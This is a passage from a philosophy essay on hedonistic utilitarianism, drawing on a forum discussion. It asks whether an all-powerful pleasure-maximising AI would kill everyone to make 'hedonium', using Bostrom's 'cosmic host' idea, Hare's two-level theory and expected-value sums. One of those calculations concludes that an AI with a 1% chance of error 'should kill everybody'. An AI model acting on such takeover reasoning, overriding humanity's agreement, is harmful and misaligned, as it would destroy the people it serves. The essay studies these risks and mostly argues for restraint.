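The first participant replied that the dictator might be living in a simulation built to reveal how such rulers behave, or might one day meet alien civilisations. The dictator's choice might also be evidence of what rulers with other values are choosing on other planets. Bostrom (2022) explores a related idea in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, that of a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as superintelligences or galactic civilisations. A worker who takes orders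 only from a junior manager still has reason to care what the senior manager wants. Likewise, an agent with no rivals on its own planet might do well to be modest and cooperative. Bostrom thinks some investment in this is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of working.

This reasoning seems a fragile basis for humanity's survival. As the critic pointed out, it could contain an error, or a discovery about the universe could undermine it. We also know very little about what a cosmic host would want. If its members were hedonists, they might disapprove of sparing the Milky Way.

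The participant accepted that a thought experiment could rule out all these considerations, and that a utilitarian dictator would then commit atrocities. They took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such a person from gaining power. Utilitarians could help by refusing to seek unaccountable power, accepting outside scrutiny, and handing authority to people with less radical views.

Those measures have to come before anyone becomes all-powerful, which is when the argument for cooperation is strongest. There are few hedonists, so they are more likely to suffer from somebody else's takeover than to carry out their own. They would do well to agree now that nobody may build an AI that overrides everyone else. But an AI that strictly maximises pleasure will break the agreement as soon as doing so produces more pleasure, so to keep their word, hedonists would have to build an AI that doesn't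 fully follow their theory.

### Rules for people and rules for archangels

Utilitarians have long argued that people produce better results by following firm rules against killing and coercion than by calculating each case. The best-known version comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles. *Richard Hare*, an introduction to his work, gives the examples of not stealing and not breaking promises. At the critical level, people ask which principles or acts would have the best consequences. *Moral Thinking*, a London Review of Books review of Hare's book of that name, describes the general principles as guides for people who must act with little time to think and imperfect knowledge of the facts.

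For a hedonist, the case for a rule depends on how often she would be wrong to break it. Suppose killing everyone would gain 1 unit of value if her calculations were correct and lose 20 if they were not. If there is a 10% chance that she has made a mistake, the expected result is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so she should keep the rule. She would do better to break it only if her chance of error were below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Human beings who have concluded that they should kill large numbers of people for the greater good have surely been wrong more often than that.

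In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no rule for their situation. They must then turn to the critical level, where only consequences count. An AI might face this problem constantly. A rule against operating on people without consent could conflict with a rule against leaving them in pain, and traditional morality has no rule about turning distant galaxies into hedonium.

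Hare also imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. It could survey the consequences of every possible act, so it would not need intuitive rules. A powerful AI might seem to be in the same position. If so, the rule-based argument wouldn't protect anyone from it.

However, an AI that nobody could resist would have no reason to fear prison, or the panic and distrust that usually follow when someone breaks a rule against killing. It might still be wrong about whether hedonium feels anything, and its power would not help it find out. Its power could even make mistakes more likely, because nobody could stop it long enough to point one out. So the rule can still hold when nobody can resist the AI, as long as the AI's judgement is poor enough. In the example above, an AI with a 10% chance of error should not kill anyone, but one with a 1% chance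 should kill everybody.

The forum participant who would recommend killing everyone if the theory implied it replied instead that anyone powerful enough to do so would also have better ways to increase well-being, so killing would probably not be the best option. That may be true of a lone person with a dangerous virus, but for an AI that can make hedonium, the better way to increase pleasure may involve killing everyone.

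### A ban that hedonists would one day lift

Together, these arguments give a hedonistic utilitarian good reason to support a prohibition now. Nobody knows how to make hedonium or how to test whether it feels anything, hedonists are too few to impose their wishes safely, and neither people nor AI systems judge reliably enough to be trusted with everyone's life.

The hedonist would lose most of her reasons for restraint if scientists identified the physical basis of pleasure and an AI with an excellent record of judgement gained unchallengeable power. A pluralist or a rights theorist would still object as strongly as before. The discoveries that would end the hedonist's support for the ban are much the same ones that would make it possible to produce hedonium on a large scale, so the ban might lapse just when people needed it.

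Someone who delays hedonium because she might be wrong has the same reason not to ban it permanently. One forum participant thinks there is a substantial probability that spreading hedonium is right and would produce orders of magnitude more value than anything like human civilisation. They see a serious existential risk in shaping the whole future around our current values before we are much surer of them.

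The hedonist and her allies would also disagree if everyone consented. In a variant of the replacement case, nearly all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe when someone invents a way to replace them with happier beings. If they all agreed to be replaced, nobody would be coerced and there would be no conflict to avoid. One participant in the discussion found this much less repugnant than replacement by force. A pluralist could agree and still think the universe had lost nearly everything that made it good.

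The hedonist's temporary opposition to imposing wireheading could still decide a vote under the near-unanimous rule. In the earlier example, theories with 88% of a woman's credence reject imposed wireheading. If the option is "wirehead everyone this century" and her 4% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism also counts against it, the total rises to 92%, which is enough for a 90% rule. This holds even if the hedonists who care only about existing people refuse to wait. If the option is "wirehead everyone once we know it will work", the total falls back to 88% because hedonistic utilitarianism no longer counts against it.
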